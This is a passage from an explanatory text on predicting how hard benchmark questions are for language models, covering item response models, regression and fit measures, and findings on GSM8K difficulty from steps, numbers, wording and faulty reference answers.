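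Showing the judge the reference answer is the more serious leak. When the judge sees a worked solution before deciding whether a problem needs several steps, its mark depends on how someone wrote that solution, just as the operation counts do. The judge also has information that the solver lacked. A model solving the macaroni problem has to work out that it must convert dollars to cents, while the judge sees "480 cents" in the first line of the solution. This is a problem for a router, which has to predict whether a model will solve a question that nobody has answered yet, but it hardly matters for a test writer, who already has the answer. The hypothesis about faulty reference answers is the extreme case, because a judge cannot mark it from the question alone.

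## How features are fitted to difficulty

Once every item has a difficulty and a list of features, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to the difficulty. The method dates to 1973, when the psychologist Gerhard Fischer wanted to break school subjects into small units that learners could master one at a time, and to measure how hard each unit was.

### Difficulty as a sum of operations

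Fischer's linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch model but no longer lets every item have a free difficulty of its own. The difficulty has to be a weighted sum of the operations that the item requires:

b = Σ q·η + c

For each operation, q is the number of times the item requires it, and η (eta) is how much it adds to the difficulty each time. The model includes the constant c because the zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary. Experts enter the values of q in a table that psychometricians call a Q-matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each operation. Fitting the model to people's answers gives the values of η and c.

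With made-up weights, each division in the macaroni problem adds 0.5 to the difficulty b, comparing two prices adds 0.4, converting dollars to cents adds 1.2, and c is −1. The problem needs two divisions, one comparison and one conversion, so b = 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.6. A model with ability 1 solves it about 35% of the time. Without the conversion, b falls to 0.4 and the same model succeeds about 65% of the time. The weighted sum assumes that a conversion adds the same 1.2 to an easy problem as to a hard one.

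*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes Fischer's first application of the model, to a calculus test with 29 items. Fischer proposed that solving the items required eight rules, such as the quotient rule and the derivative of sin x. Six of the eight had a significant effect on difficulty; the product rule and the derivative of exp x did not. Item difficulties calculated from the rules' weights correlated at 0.87 with the ordinary Rasch difficulties, so the eight rules accounted for about three quarters of the variation in difficulty.

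The model assumes that two items needing the same operations have exactly the same difficulty, which is rarely true of real questions. Around 1980, Kubinger applied it to a university statistics exam and found that the operations, which included checking whether the data were paired and whether they followed a normal distribution, did not account for the item difficulties. The model fitted as well as the plain Rasch model only after Kubinger added each item's position in the booklet and the length of its text, neither of which the exam was supposed to test.

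Later researchers added an error term to the model for whatever the operations miss, so that b = Σ q·η + c + ε. This also changes how certain the weights look. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, tested 570 people on puzzles that ask for the next number in a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Five operations accounted for 69% of the variance in difficulty among the 49 puzzles they kept. All five had significant effects in Fischer's strict version, but with the error term, the effect of recognizing a simple succession was no longer distinguishable from zero.

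The strict version treated thousands of answers as separate pieces of evidence about each operation, but a test with 49 puzzles has only 49 difficulties to explain, however many people take it.

### Regression, trees and classifiers

Most studies of question difficulty for language models first fit an item response model to estimate how hard each question is, then run an ordinary regression of those difficulties on the questions' features. The regression chooses the feature weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Using one difficulty per question avoids overstating the amount of evidence, because the 6.6 million answers behind GSM8K yield only 1,319 difficulties.

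*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyzes MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open models, then regressed it on nine features that a program can extract from the question, including sentence nesting, word rarity and the density of names. Eight of the nine features were statistically significant, but all nine together explained only 3.6% of the variance in difficulty. With this many questions, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Paquin and Jain also point out that questions in one subject share authors, sources and format, so the effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042.

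LASSO, which Cui and colleagues use to choose among hypotheses, minimizes

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where a larger λ pushes more weights to zero. They then fit the surviving hypotheses with an ordinary regression, which has no penalty to shrink the weights.

Decision trees can represent a feature that matters only in combination with another, which a weighted sum can do only if someone adds the combination as a feature. A tree splits items on one feature after another, so it could learn that a unit conversion adds difficulty only in long problems. According to *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Razavi and Powers had a language model rate 20 features of mathematics items and 13 of reading items, then gave the ratings to tree-based models. Trees need more data than a regression and are harder to interpret, since no single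 number describes a feature's contribution.

Classifiers skip the difficulty estimate and predict whether one particular model will solve an item. Logistic regression, the simplest, turns out to be Fischer's model with a single test-taker. Replace b in the Rasch formula with the weighted sum, and the model's ability merges with the constant:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ − Σ q·η))), where w₀ = θ − c

The weights then show what is hard for that model, including any difficulties specific to it. Srivatsa and Kochmar trained similar classifiers on the problems that a model always or never solved.

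Hoyl (2026), in *Synthetic Student Responses*, estimated how difficult questions are for people rather than language models, using about 252,000 answers from 1,875 students on a Chilean mathematics platform. A neural network learned to predict whether a given student would answer a given question correctly, partly from features that a language model had rated, such as the number of solution steps and likely misconceptions. Hoyl then fitted a Rasch model to the predicted answers. On 470 questions that the network had not seen, the resulting difficulties had a correlation of about 0.78 with the real ones.

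### Measuring the fit on new items

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the features account for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

Byrd and Srivastava (2022), in *Predicting Difficulty and Discrimination of Natural Language Questions*, used HotpotQA, whose questions require a reader to combine two paragraphs. They trained 148 copies of one question-answering model, DFGN, for different lengths of time and on different fractions of the data, and estimated each question's difficulty from the copies' answers. On 1,000 test questions, always guessing the average difficulty gave a mean squared error of 5.69. A predictor using all available features of the questions, answers and source paragraphs reduced the error to 4.72, an R² of 0.17.

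Byrd and Srivastava also predicted discrimination, a second number that some item response models give each item. It multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − b)))

When α is high, the chance of success rises steeply with ability, so the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones. The test R² for discrimination was 0.13. Some questions had a negative α, meaning that better models did worse on them. This happened mainly because exact-match scoring marked some of the best models wrong when their answers contained the reference answer or were part of it.

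R² on new items can be negative, because a predictor can do worse than always guessing the average difficulty. In *A quantitative study of NLP approaches to question difficulty estimation*, Benedetto (2023) compared methods for estimating difficulty on school questions whose difficulty for students was known. On one set of science questions, always guessing the most common grade level gave an R² of −0.60, and BERT, a language model from 2018, gave −0.02 when given only the question text.

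A fit on the same items that supplied the weights (an in-sample fit) cannot do worse than the average, and it improves with every feature, useful or not. Researchers partly correct for this with adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of items and k the number of features. With 200 items and 40 features, an R² of 0.50 becomes an adjusted R² of 0.37. Cui and colleagues fit the hypotheses to the test items and report the adjusted R². They also learn the weights from the other items and report the plain R² on the test items. The second figure is the better guide to how well the features would predict the difficulty of a new question.

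Classifiers are scored with a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen solved item above a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose a classifier gives three solved items predicted chances of success of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed items chances of 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks five of the six pairs of a solved and a failed item correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. If a model solves 90% of a benchmark, a classifier that always predicts success is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted chances, so dividing all five chances in the example by ten would leave it at 0.83.

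*Beyond Scores* (2026) used this measure to test a method derived from the Q-matrix. It listed the fine-grained abilities that each mathematics item needs, estimated those abilities for 41 language models from 90% of the items, and predicted the models' answers to the other 10%. It gave every unseen item the same neutral difficulty, so the predictions depended only on which abilities an item needed and how well a model had done on them before. The predictions beat the baselines on all three benchmarks.

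### What one feature is worth

For a yes/no feature, the simplest summary is the difference in average difficulty between items with the feature and items without it. Cohen's d divides this difference by the standard deviation within the two groups, which makes results on different scales comparable. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

A large d does not mean that a feature explains much of a benchmark, because the feature may be rare. If p is the feature's coverage, the share of the variance that it accounts for on its own is

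r² = d² / (d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The top GSM8K hypothesis in Cui and colleagues describes multistep bookkeeping, in which intermediate results go into later calculations. It applies to 51% of the test items and has a d of 0.90. Since d² is 0.81 and 1/(0.51 × 0.49) is 4.00, r² = 0.81/(0.81 + 4.00), or about 17%. The last column below lists r² for their top five hypotheses, calculated the same way.

| Property of the item | Gap in difficulty | Cohen's d | Coverage | Share of variance |
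|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires multistep bookkeeping | 1.50 | 0.90 | 51% | 17% |
| Requires deriving a rate, ratio or percentage | 2.04 | 1.17 | 9% | 10% |
| Has a wrong reference answer | 3.70 | 2.06 | 1% | 4% |
| Requires setting up an equation | 1.43 | 0.79 | 4% | 2% |
| Requires adding up or converting times | 1.06 | 0.58 | 6.5% | 2% |

A wrong reference answer affects an item's difficulty more than twice as much as bookkeeping does, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variance. Wrong answers are therefore the first thing to check when repairing the benchmark, but bookkeeping explains more of the variation in difficulty among GSM8K problems.

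The estimate for wrong answers is also the least reliable in the table, even though its 95% interval is narrower than the one for deriving a rate. Cui and colleagues give an interval of 3.04 to 4.35 for the gap, computed with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test items. Only two items are flawed, so any flawed items in a sample are copies of those two, and the interval cannot reflect how much other flawed items might differ.

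### Hypotheses against black-box predictors

A feature-based analysis gives reasons, but a neural network that reads the text may predict better. Cui and colleagues compared the two on the same items. Their strongest black-box predictor was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained further to output a difficulty. They also took the internal vectors of two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and fitted a LASSO to those. Finally, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 ten example items with their difficulties and asked for the difficulty of each test item. The table gives R² on the test items:

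| Predictor | GSM8K | BBH-structured | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses (40, 12 and 44 of them) | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa with further training | 0.362 | 0.646 | −0.038 |
| Vectors from Gemma-3-4B | 0.191 | 0.554 | −0.019 |
| Vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten examples | 0.346 | 0.139 | −0.134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ten examples | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.080 |

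The test sets are small, with 200 items for GSM8K, 280 for BBH-structured and 254 for WinoGrande. By a standard approximation, an R² of 0.37 on 200 items has a standard error of about 0.05, so the hypotheses and RoBERTa tied on GSM8K. RoBERTa was probably better on BBH-structured. No method predicted difficulty well on WinoGrande, where even people find it hard to judge from the text.

An R² of 0.37 still leaves large errors on individual questions. On GSM8K, difficulty predicted from the hypotheses is typically off by 1.44 units on the Rasch scale. If a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an error of that size means its real chance is 19% or 81%.

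The hypotheses and RoBERTa also seem to capture different information. When Cui and colleagues added the hypotheses to RoBERTa's regression as features, its R² on GSM8K rose from 0.362 to 0.468. Adding them to the regressions on the two sets of vectors raised R² by 0.18 and 0.19. With 200 items, the gain of 0.11 over RoBERTa is harder to attribute to chance than the 0.011 difference between the hypotheses and RoBERTa alone, although it comes from a single data split. On BBH-structured, adding the hypotheses raised RoBERTa's R² by only 0.008.

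One possible reason is that the six subtasks in BBH-structured are worded very differently, so a network can recognize the subtask and predict its average difficulty without representing anything about the reasoning. Paquin and Jain tested for this on MMLU, where a small text encoder reached an R² of 0.127 and a predictor given only each question's subject reached 0.135. The comparison on BBH-structured includes no predictor given only the subtask's name, so subtask recognition could account for a good deal of the 0.646. The same is true of the 0.580, since the leading hypothesis there is about ordering five or more entities.

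### Asking a model how hard a question is

Gemini and Claude were at a disadvantage. Gemini ran at its lowest thinking setting, Claude ran with extended thinking off, and both had ten examples to learn the scale from, while RoBERTa had more than a thousand items. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Across three sets, Claude's R² on BBH-structured averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.28. R² also penalizes errors of scale, so a judge that ranked every GSM8K item correctly but rated each one 1.8 units too high would score close to zero.

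Evidence of a deeper problem comes from questions written for people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the real levels by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes calling a hard item easy more than calling it medium. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the language models, at 0.578, but ConvBERT, a small encoder they trained on the questions, reached 0.625.

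The newer models did worse. GPT-5.4 scored 0.197 and labeled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reflects a curse of knowledge, in which a model that finds every question easy cannot tell which ones students will miss. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its score from 0.136 to 0.433 on the questions without figures, but the same instruction did little for most other models. Difficulty in GSM8K and BBH-structured was measured on much weaker models than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 5, so a strong model judging those questions may have a similar problem.

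### When features overlap

The shares of variance in the table of GSM8K hypotheses add up to about 35%, but this sum is valid only if the features are unrelated. HypoGenic produced seven near-duplicate GSM8K hypotheses about the number of steps or operations. By the formula above, each accounts for 13% to 20% of the variance on its own, and these shares add up to 118%, whereas all 20 HypoGenic hypotheses together reached a test R² of 0.327.

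For two features there is an exact formula. If their correlations with difficulty are r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other is r₁₂, then together they account for

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose that the number of words and the number of steps each have a correlation of 0.4 with difficulty and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Either one alone accounts for 16% of the variance in difficulty, and together they account for 17.8%. Whichever feature enters the regression last seems to add less than 2 percentage points, so the order in which a researcher adds them determines which one looks important. The individual weights also become unstable, because separating the two effects requires long problems with few steps or short problems with many, and the data contain few of either.

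Standard checks for overlap compare only the features in the regression. Paquin and Jain ran such a check on their nine features and found no serious overlap. But one of the nine, a count of reasoning operations in the question, had a correlation of 0.985 with question length, which was not in the regression. On its own, that count is little more than a measure of length. They therefore removed the part of each of their two reasoning measures that length could predict and repeated the analysis. Their main result, that the features relate to difficulty differently in science and mathematics than in other subjects, still held.

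### Importance is not cause

Trees and neural networks don't give each feature a single weight, so researchers often rank their features by permutation importance. They shuffle one feature's values among the items, which breaks its link with difficulty, and measure how much the prediction error grows. Overlap between features distorts this ranking too. If a predictor uses both word count and step count, shuffling one raises the error only a little because the other still carries most of the same information, so both can rank near the bottom.

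In Byrd and Srivastava's study, the most important feature for difficulty was the number of commas in the answer. Shuffling it raised the mean squared error by 0.06, from 5.14. Commas may simply mark answers that contain lists, dates or full place names, rather than make questions hard themselves. For discrimination, the top feature was the number of numerals in the answer, plausibly because DFGN is weak at numerical operations and only the copies with the most training got such questions right. If so, the pattern reflects DFGN in particular. Byrd and Srivastava warn that their pool of 148 copies of one model may have produced other similar patterns.

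They also edited a question on which the prediction had been badly off. Changing the answer to a date raised the predicted difficulty from −0.51 to 0.53, and changing it to "yes" raised it to 1.02. These numbers show what the predictor had learned to associate with difficulty. Testing whether the edited question is really harder for models takes a separate experiment.

### Which items go into the fit

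Srivatsa and Kochmar trained only on problems that were always or never solved. This gives clean labels, but it also makes features look more predictive than they are, because it leaves out problems of middling difficulty. As a rough guide, if a feature and difficulty both follow a bell curve and the feature explains 16% of the variance in difficulty over a whole benchmark, it explains about 26% among only the hardest and easiest quarters of the items. A classifier trained this way also sees no items that a model solves half the time, so it will tend to give such items probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

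Byrd and Srivastava dropped every question that all or none of the 148 copies solved, because such questions have no finite difficulty estimate without a prior. Their R² of 0.17 therefore applies only to questions of intermediate difficulty, and their analysis could not detect features that make a question impossible for every copy.

### Too many features for too few items

A regression with enough features will fit any set of item difficulties. Even if k features have nothing to do with difficulty, an in-sample fit to n items gives an average R² of k/(n − 1). Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, showed how large this effect is on short tests. They replaced the experts' Q-matrices for two English tests with thousands of random tables of zeros and ones. One test had 17 items and five operations, and the other had 23 items and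 six. The difficulties predicted from the random tables had an average correlation of between 0.50 and 0.55 with the Rasch difficulties, close to what the formula implies.

The experts' table for the 23-item listening test reached 0.85, higher than at least 95% of random tables. For the 17-item reading test, their table reached 0.72 and more than 5% of random tables did better, so the operations the experts listed may explain very little. The margin over chance is larger for Fischer's calculus test, where Fischer's rules accounted for 76% of the variance, while eight random features on 29 items would account for about 29%.

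Searching through candidates adds to the problem. Cui and colleagues chose from 233 merged hypotheses on GSM8K using 400 items. If none of the 233 were related to difficulty, about 12 would still pass a 5% significance test. This doesn't inflate their test R², because they chose the hypotheses and learned the weights without the 200 test items. Their adjusted R² is less protected. To show how it grows with the number of hypotheses, they added them one at a time, each time taking whichever raised R² the most on those same test items. The adjustment accounts for the number of features in the regression, but not the number they tried.

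## What makes mathematics problems hard

Most of what researchers know about what makes mathematics problems hard for language models comes from GSM8K. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 213 studies that gave word problems to language models, and 146 of them used GSM8K. Srivatsa and Kochmar's analysis dates from when open models still failed many GSM8K problems. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much countable features can explain about a single model's failures.

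### Problems that a model always or never solves

Srivatsa and Kochmar trained classifiers to tell the problems that a model solved on all five attempts from those it never solved. For each of their four models they tried logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest, which is a large number of decision trees that vote. They first dropped features until no two of the remaining ones had a rank correlation above 0.5. Random forests did best for all four models. The table compares them with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, and with RoBERTa, which read the question and the reference solution:

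| Model | Always predicting the common outcome | Random forest | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 71.9% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Llama2-70B | 60.1% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| MetaMath-13B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 70.1% |

The random forests were most accurate for Mistral-7B, at 81.4%, but that is only 2.9 points better than the simple rule. The features helped most with Llama2-70B, where they added 11.6 points. Srivatsa and Kochmar tuned the classifiers' settings on 15% of the test problems, so all these accuracies are probably a little too high.

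The random forest's result for MetaMath-13B is worse than it looks, because it identified almost none of the problems that this model never solved. MetaMath-13B solved 69% of GSM8K's training problems on every attempt, but only 40% of the test problems. Llama2-70B did so for 33% and 32%. MetaMath-13B's additional mathematics training therefore probably included the GSM8K training problems or close variants of them. The random forest was trained on those same problems, and no feature of a problem's text can show that a model was trained on it.

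Srivatsa and Kochmar ranked all 23 features by importance and averaged the ranks over classifiers and models. The number of noun phrases came first, with an average rank of 1.2. The rarity of the numerals in the question and the number of uses of the most frequent operation followed, both at 4.0. The diversity of operations and the rarity of numerals in the solution both averaged 4.4. Word rarity, reading grade, world knowledge and sentence nesting came next.

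The top feature, the number of noun phrases, is probably a stand-in for question length. Longer questions contain more noun phrases, and when two features overlap that much, the pruning step keeps only one. An importance rank shows how much a classifier relied on a feature, but not whether high or low values went with failure. Srivatsa and Kochmar conclude that a high diversity of operations makes problems hard, but their measure is highest for solutions with a single operation. The classifiers may have learned that low values, which are typical of long solutions, go with failure. The rarity of numerals barely varies for the Llama2 models, so its high rank is also hard to interpret.

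A second analysis shows whether each feature goes with higher or lower success. It compares success rates on either side of many cutoffs and keeps the cutoff with the largest gap for each one. Llama2-70B's success rate was 30 percentage points lower on questions of more than about 97 words, and 29 points lower on problems with more than four additions. Few questions are that long, since the average is 46 words, and picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates its size.

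The kind of feature that best predicted failures also differed among the four models. Mathematical features alone gave the best classifiers for Llama2-13B, while world knowledge features were enough for Mistral-7B. This would be expected if the classifiers were partly learning each model's quirks.

### Comparing problems with similar mathematics

Long questions usually need more operations, so Srivatsa and Kochmar tried to isolate the effect of wording. They sorted the 7,473 training problems into 100 clusters by their mathematical features, using k-means clustering, which groups items whose feature values lie close together. Problems within a cluster have similar mathematics, so a link between wording and success there is less likely to be due to the number of operations.

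They report rank correlations from four clusters:

| Wording feature | Problems in the cluster | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of words | 14 | −0.82 |
| Depth of sentence nesting | 27 | −0.64 |
| Reading grade | 51 | −0.51 |
| Number of words | 62 | −0.43 |

All of these correlations link harder wording to more failures, but Srivatsa and Kochmar picked them as notable examples from 100 clusters. With nine wording features, there are 900 correlations, and about one would pass their significance threshold of 0.001 by chance alone. They do not say how many of the other correlations were weak or pointed the other way.

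The strongest correlation, −0.82, comes from the smallest cluster, which has 14 problems. With so few problems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.9, and choosing the most striking clusters makes an overestimate likely. The correlation of −0.43 in the largest cluster is more believable but weaker, accounting for about 18% of the variation in success ranks. Srivatsa and Kochmar say that a proper test would need paraphrases of the same problem.

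### What the hypotheses add

Cui and colleagues estimated difficulty from 5,000 models, so the quirks of one model matter much less. Their leading hypotheses about what makes GSM8K problems hard mostly concern the reasoning required. Problems were 1.50 units harder on the Rasch scale if they required multistep bookkeeping, 2.04 units harder if they required deriving a rate, ratio or percentage, and 1.43 units harder if they required setting up an equation.

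The Rasch formula converts these gaps into chances of success. A model that solves an ordinary problem 73% of the time would solve one that is 1.50 units harder 38% of the time, and one that is 2.04 units harder 26% of the time.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing these hypotheses with similar ones that had little effect. The 47% of test problems that mention a rate or a unit price, such as dollars per hour, are only 0.09 units harder than the others. Problems that ask for a percentage of some quantity are about 0.2 units harder, which is within the margin of error. So mentioning a rate adds little difficulty by itself. Finding Ana's pay for 6 hours at $15 an hour is easy. Finding her pay for 10 hours, given only that she earned $90 in 6 hours, is harder because the solver first has to see that an hourly rate would help.

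Other hypotheses on the list fit the same explanation. Problems that require working backwards from a final state, like the sticker problem, are 1.16 units harder, and problems that require inferring a missing value from several facts are 1.11 units harder. By contrast, the 94% of problems that need an intermediate value the question doesn't ask for are only 0.04 units harder than the rest.

Several of these estimates are based on few problems. Of the 200 test items, 18 require deriving a rate and 8 require an equation. The interval for the equation gap is 0.52 to 2.32. The gap for problems that add up or convert times is 1.06, with an interval of −0.24 to 2.52, so it could be zero.

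### Faulty questions among the hard ones

The largest effect on the list, 3.70 units for the two items with a wrong reference answer, is unrelated to mathematics. Faulty items will therefore be overrepresented in any "hard subset" built by keeping a benchmark's most difficult items.

By a rough calculation, faulty problems could make up a sizable share of the hardest ones. If 1% of the 1,319 test problems are faulty, there are about 13 of them, with an average difficulty of about 4.8. If difficulties follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that Cui and colleagues report, the hardest tenth begins at about 3.5. Most of the 13 would therefore be among the hardest 132 problems and make up nearly 10% of them. Among the hardest 26, the share could be close to a quarter, and even a perfect model could not score much above 75% on them. The true figures may be lower, since Kordi and colleagues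 found wrong labels in less than 4% of the hardest tenth.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, set out to remove faulty problems from benchmarks. They call the result a platinum benchmark, one on which a score of 100% is possible. They gave 300 GSM8K problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They relabeled problems with a wrong reference answer and removed those with a badly written question. The number of faults found this way is a lower bound, because the method misses any faulty problem on which all the models agree with the reference answer.

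Only one problem had a wrong answer, but 26 had a faulty question, which left 274 problems. One discarded problem describes ten stalls of 20 cows each, then has a farmer divide 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls". By this count about 9% of the sample was faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. Both figures are well above the 2% that GSM8K's creators estimated, partly because Vendrow and colleagues also counted ambiguous wording as a fault.

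The 24 models tested, which were current in January 2025, averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 problems and 5.2 on the cleaned set, so faulty questions caused about half of their errors. In the pool that Cui and colleagues used, the average model failed most GSM8K problems, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the variation in difficulty. For strong models, however, they are one of the main reasons a GSM8K problem looks hard.

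### Steps, numbers and wording

A problem can be hard because it takes many steps, because its numbers are large, or because its text is difficult to interpret. These three loads tend to rise together, so researchers have to separate them. *SMART (2025)* does so by design, with test questions that vary the irrelevant sentences, the reasoning steps or the digits. For existing problems, the hypotheses in the study by Cui and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because all of them apply to the same 200 items. The last column gives the share of the variance in difficulty that each property accounts for on its own:

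| Property | Load | Gap in difficulty | Coverage | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs four or more operations | Steps | 1.57 | 46% | 18% |
| Has numbers in the thousands | Numbers | 1.21 | 16% | 6% |
| Has decimal numbers | Numbers | 0.05 | 9% | 0% |
| Has a relatively long text | Wording | 1.30 | 13% | 6% |
| Has a number that the main calculation does not use | Wording | 1.43 | 8.5% | 5% |

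The number of steps accounts for about three times as much of the variance as either of the other loads. The shares overlap because long texts often describe problems with many steps. The step count is also uncertain. The judge marked 46% of the items for the step hypothesis but only 26% for one with nearly the same meaning, that a problem needs more than three distinct arithmetic operations. The gap was 1.57 for the first hypothesis and 0.74 for the second.

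Wei, Luan and colleagues (2023) had reached the same ranking of steps and digits three years earlier in *CMATH*. They collected 1,700 word problems from Chinese elementary-school workbooks and exams. They counted the steps in each problem by hand and used a program to count the digits in the longest number in the problem or its answer. Every model's accuracy fell as either count rose, but it fell more steeply with steps, so they concluded that steps generally matter more.

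Comparing the slope per step with the slope per digit is weak evidence that steps matter more, because the two slopes are in different units. Both counts also tend to rise with school grade, along with everything else that changes between grades. The averages for grades 4 and 5 are stronger evidence. From grade 4 to grade 5, the average number of digits falls from 3.3 to 2.7, while the average number of steps rises from 2.1 to 2.7. If digits mattered more, grade 5 should have been easier, but accuracy fell. ChatGPT passed the grade 4 problems, with at least 60% correct, and failed the grade 5 problems. New topics in grade 5 may also have contributed to the drop.

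### How errors accumulate over steps

The simplest explanation for the effect of steps is that every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a model gets each step right 98% of the time, that one wrong step spoils the answer, and that steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten steps:

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps |
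|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% | 35% |

This calculation does not quite agree with Fischer's model, in which each extra operation adds a fixed amount to the difficulty. When errors are rare, the odds of failure grow almost in proportion to the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about 0.7 Rasch units. Going from two steps to four then adds about as much difficulty as going from four to eight. Going from two steps to eight adds 1.4 units for a language model that gets each step right 98% of the time and 2.2 units for one that does so 80% of the time, whereas the Rasch model assumes the same increase for every language model.

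Errors on successive steps may not be independent, so a model can do better or worse on a long problem than its accuracy on single steps predicts. Strohmaier and colleagues describe GSM8K-Scheherazade, a 2024 dataset that chains GSM8K problems together so that each one needs the answer to the one before. GPT-4o solved 97% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 74% of the chains of ten (0.97¹⁰), but it solved only 50%, which implies an average accuracy of about 93% per problem. Later problems in a chain are harder than the same problems alone because the model must also carry each result into an unrelated story and put it in the right place.

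Errors can also cluster, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. A model that misreads a problem may get half of its steps wrong, but it fails only that one problem. If a model gets 98% of all steps right, and all its wrong steps fall in the 4% of problems that it misreads, it solves 96% of ten-step problems instead of 82%. Models can also correct their own mistakes. Correcting half of them raises a model's effective accuracy from 98% to 99% per step, and its chance of solving a ten-step problem from 82% to 90%.

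### Why large numbers cause errors

Larger numbers make each calculation harder without changing the method of solution. Many models split a long number into several tokens and produce them one at a time. In 347 × 268 = 92,996, the last digit follows from 7 × 8 alone, and the first from a rough estimate (350 × 270 = 94,500). The middle digits depend on most of the nine single-digit products and on the carries between them. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), models rely on matching patterns instead of following an arithmetic procedure, and they struggle most with the middle digits.

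*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that almost all the models it covers compared and sorted numbers perfectly and were very good at addition. On multiplication and division, no model that answered without extended reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close its answers were to the correct ones. Models that reasoned at length did better, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. An operation count that treats an addition and a multiplication as one step each will therefore miss part of the difficulty.

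Larger numbers also make word problems harder. In one comparison reported by Strohmaier and colleagues, a GPT-3 model solved 19.7% of the original problems and 5.0% of versions with larger numbers, a difference of about 1.5 Rasch units. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8, counts digits much as Wei and colleagues do. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored over 80% on problems with at most two digits and about 75% on those with five. GPT-4 scored 58% on the five-digit problems. These averages do not control for the number of solution steps, so some of the decline may come from longer solutions.

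The clearest attempt to separate them grew out of a dispute about reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that 25 models did worse on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions also contained larger numbers. They measured the digit load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits:

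γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The digit load γ is 3.7 for the marble problem, which uses the numbers 5, 50 and 20, and only 1.8 for the sticker problem, which uses 9 and 7, although the sticker problem is much harder. Digit load therefore cannot explain difficulty by itself, but it may explain why the same problem is harder with some numbers than with others.

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 open models and fitted a regression that gave each original problem its own baseline difficulty. Only eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. Larger numbers predicted errors for four of these eight. For four of the eight, the drop was no longer significant once the regression accounted for γ. When the models wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight. This suggests that the affected models had often set up the right calculation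 but made arithmetic mistakes.

The evidence has limits. A drop that is not significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems, and Długosz and colleagues selected the eight models before correcting for the number of tests. The models are also small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that different loads affect different models. Phi-2 remained less accurate on the new versions until it could use Python for the arithmetic. Gemma-2B did better when its worked examples first listed the given quantities and the target, which helps with bookkeeping.

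### How wording causes errors

Before calculating, the solver has to decide which numbers matter and what they refer to. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant facts to a problem in which 15 fish are on a plate, a kitten eats some, and 10 remain. ChatGPT correctly answered 5 to the original problem. When the problem specified three kittens and divided the 15 fish into 10 carp and 5 belt fish, ChatGPT answered that it could not be solved without knowing how many of each kind the kittens ate. GPT-4 still answered 5.

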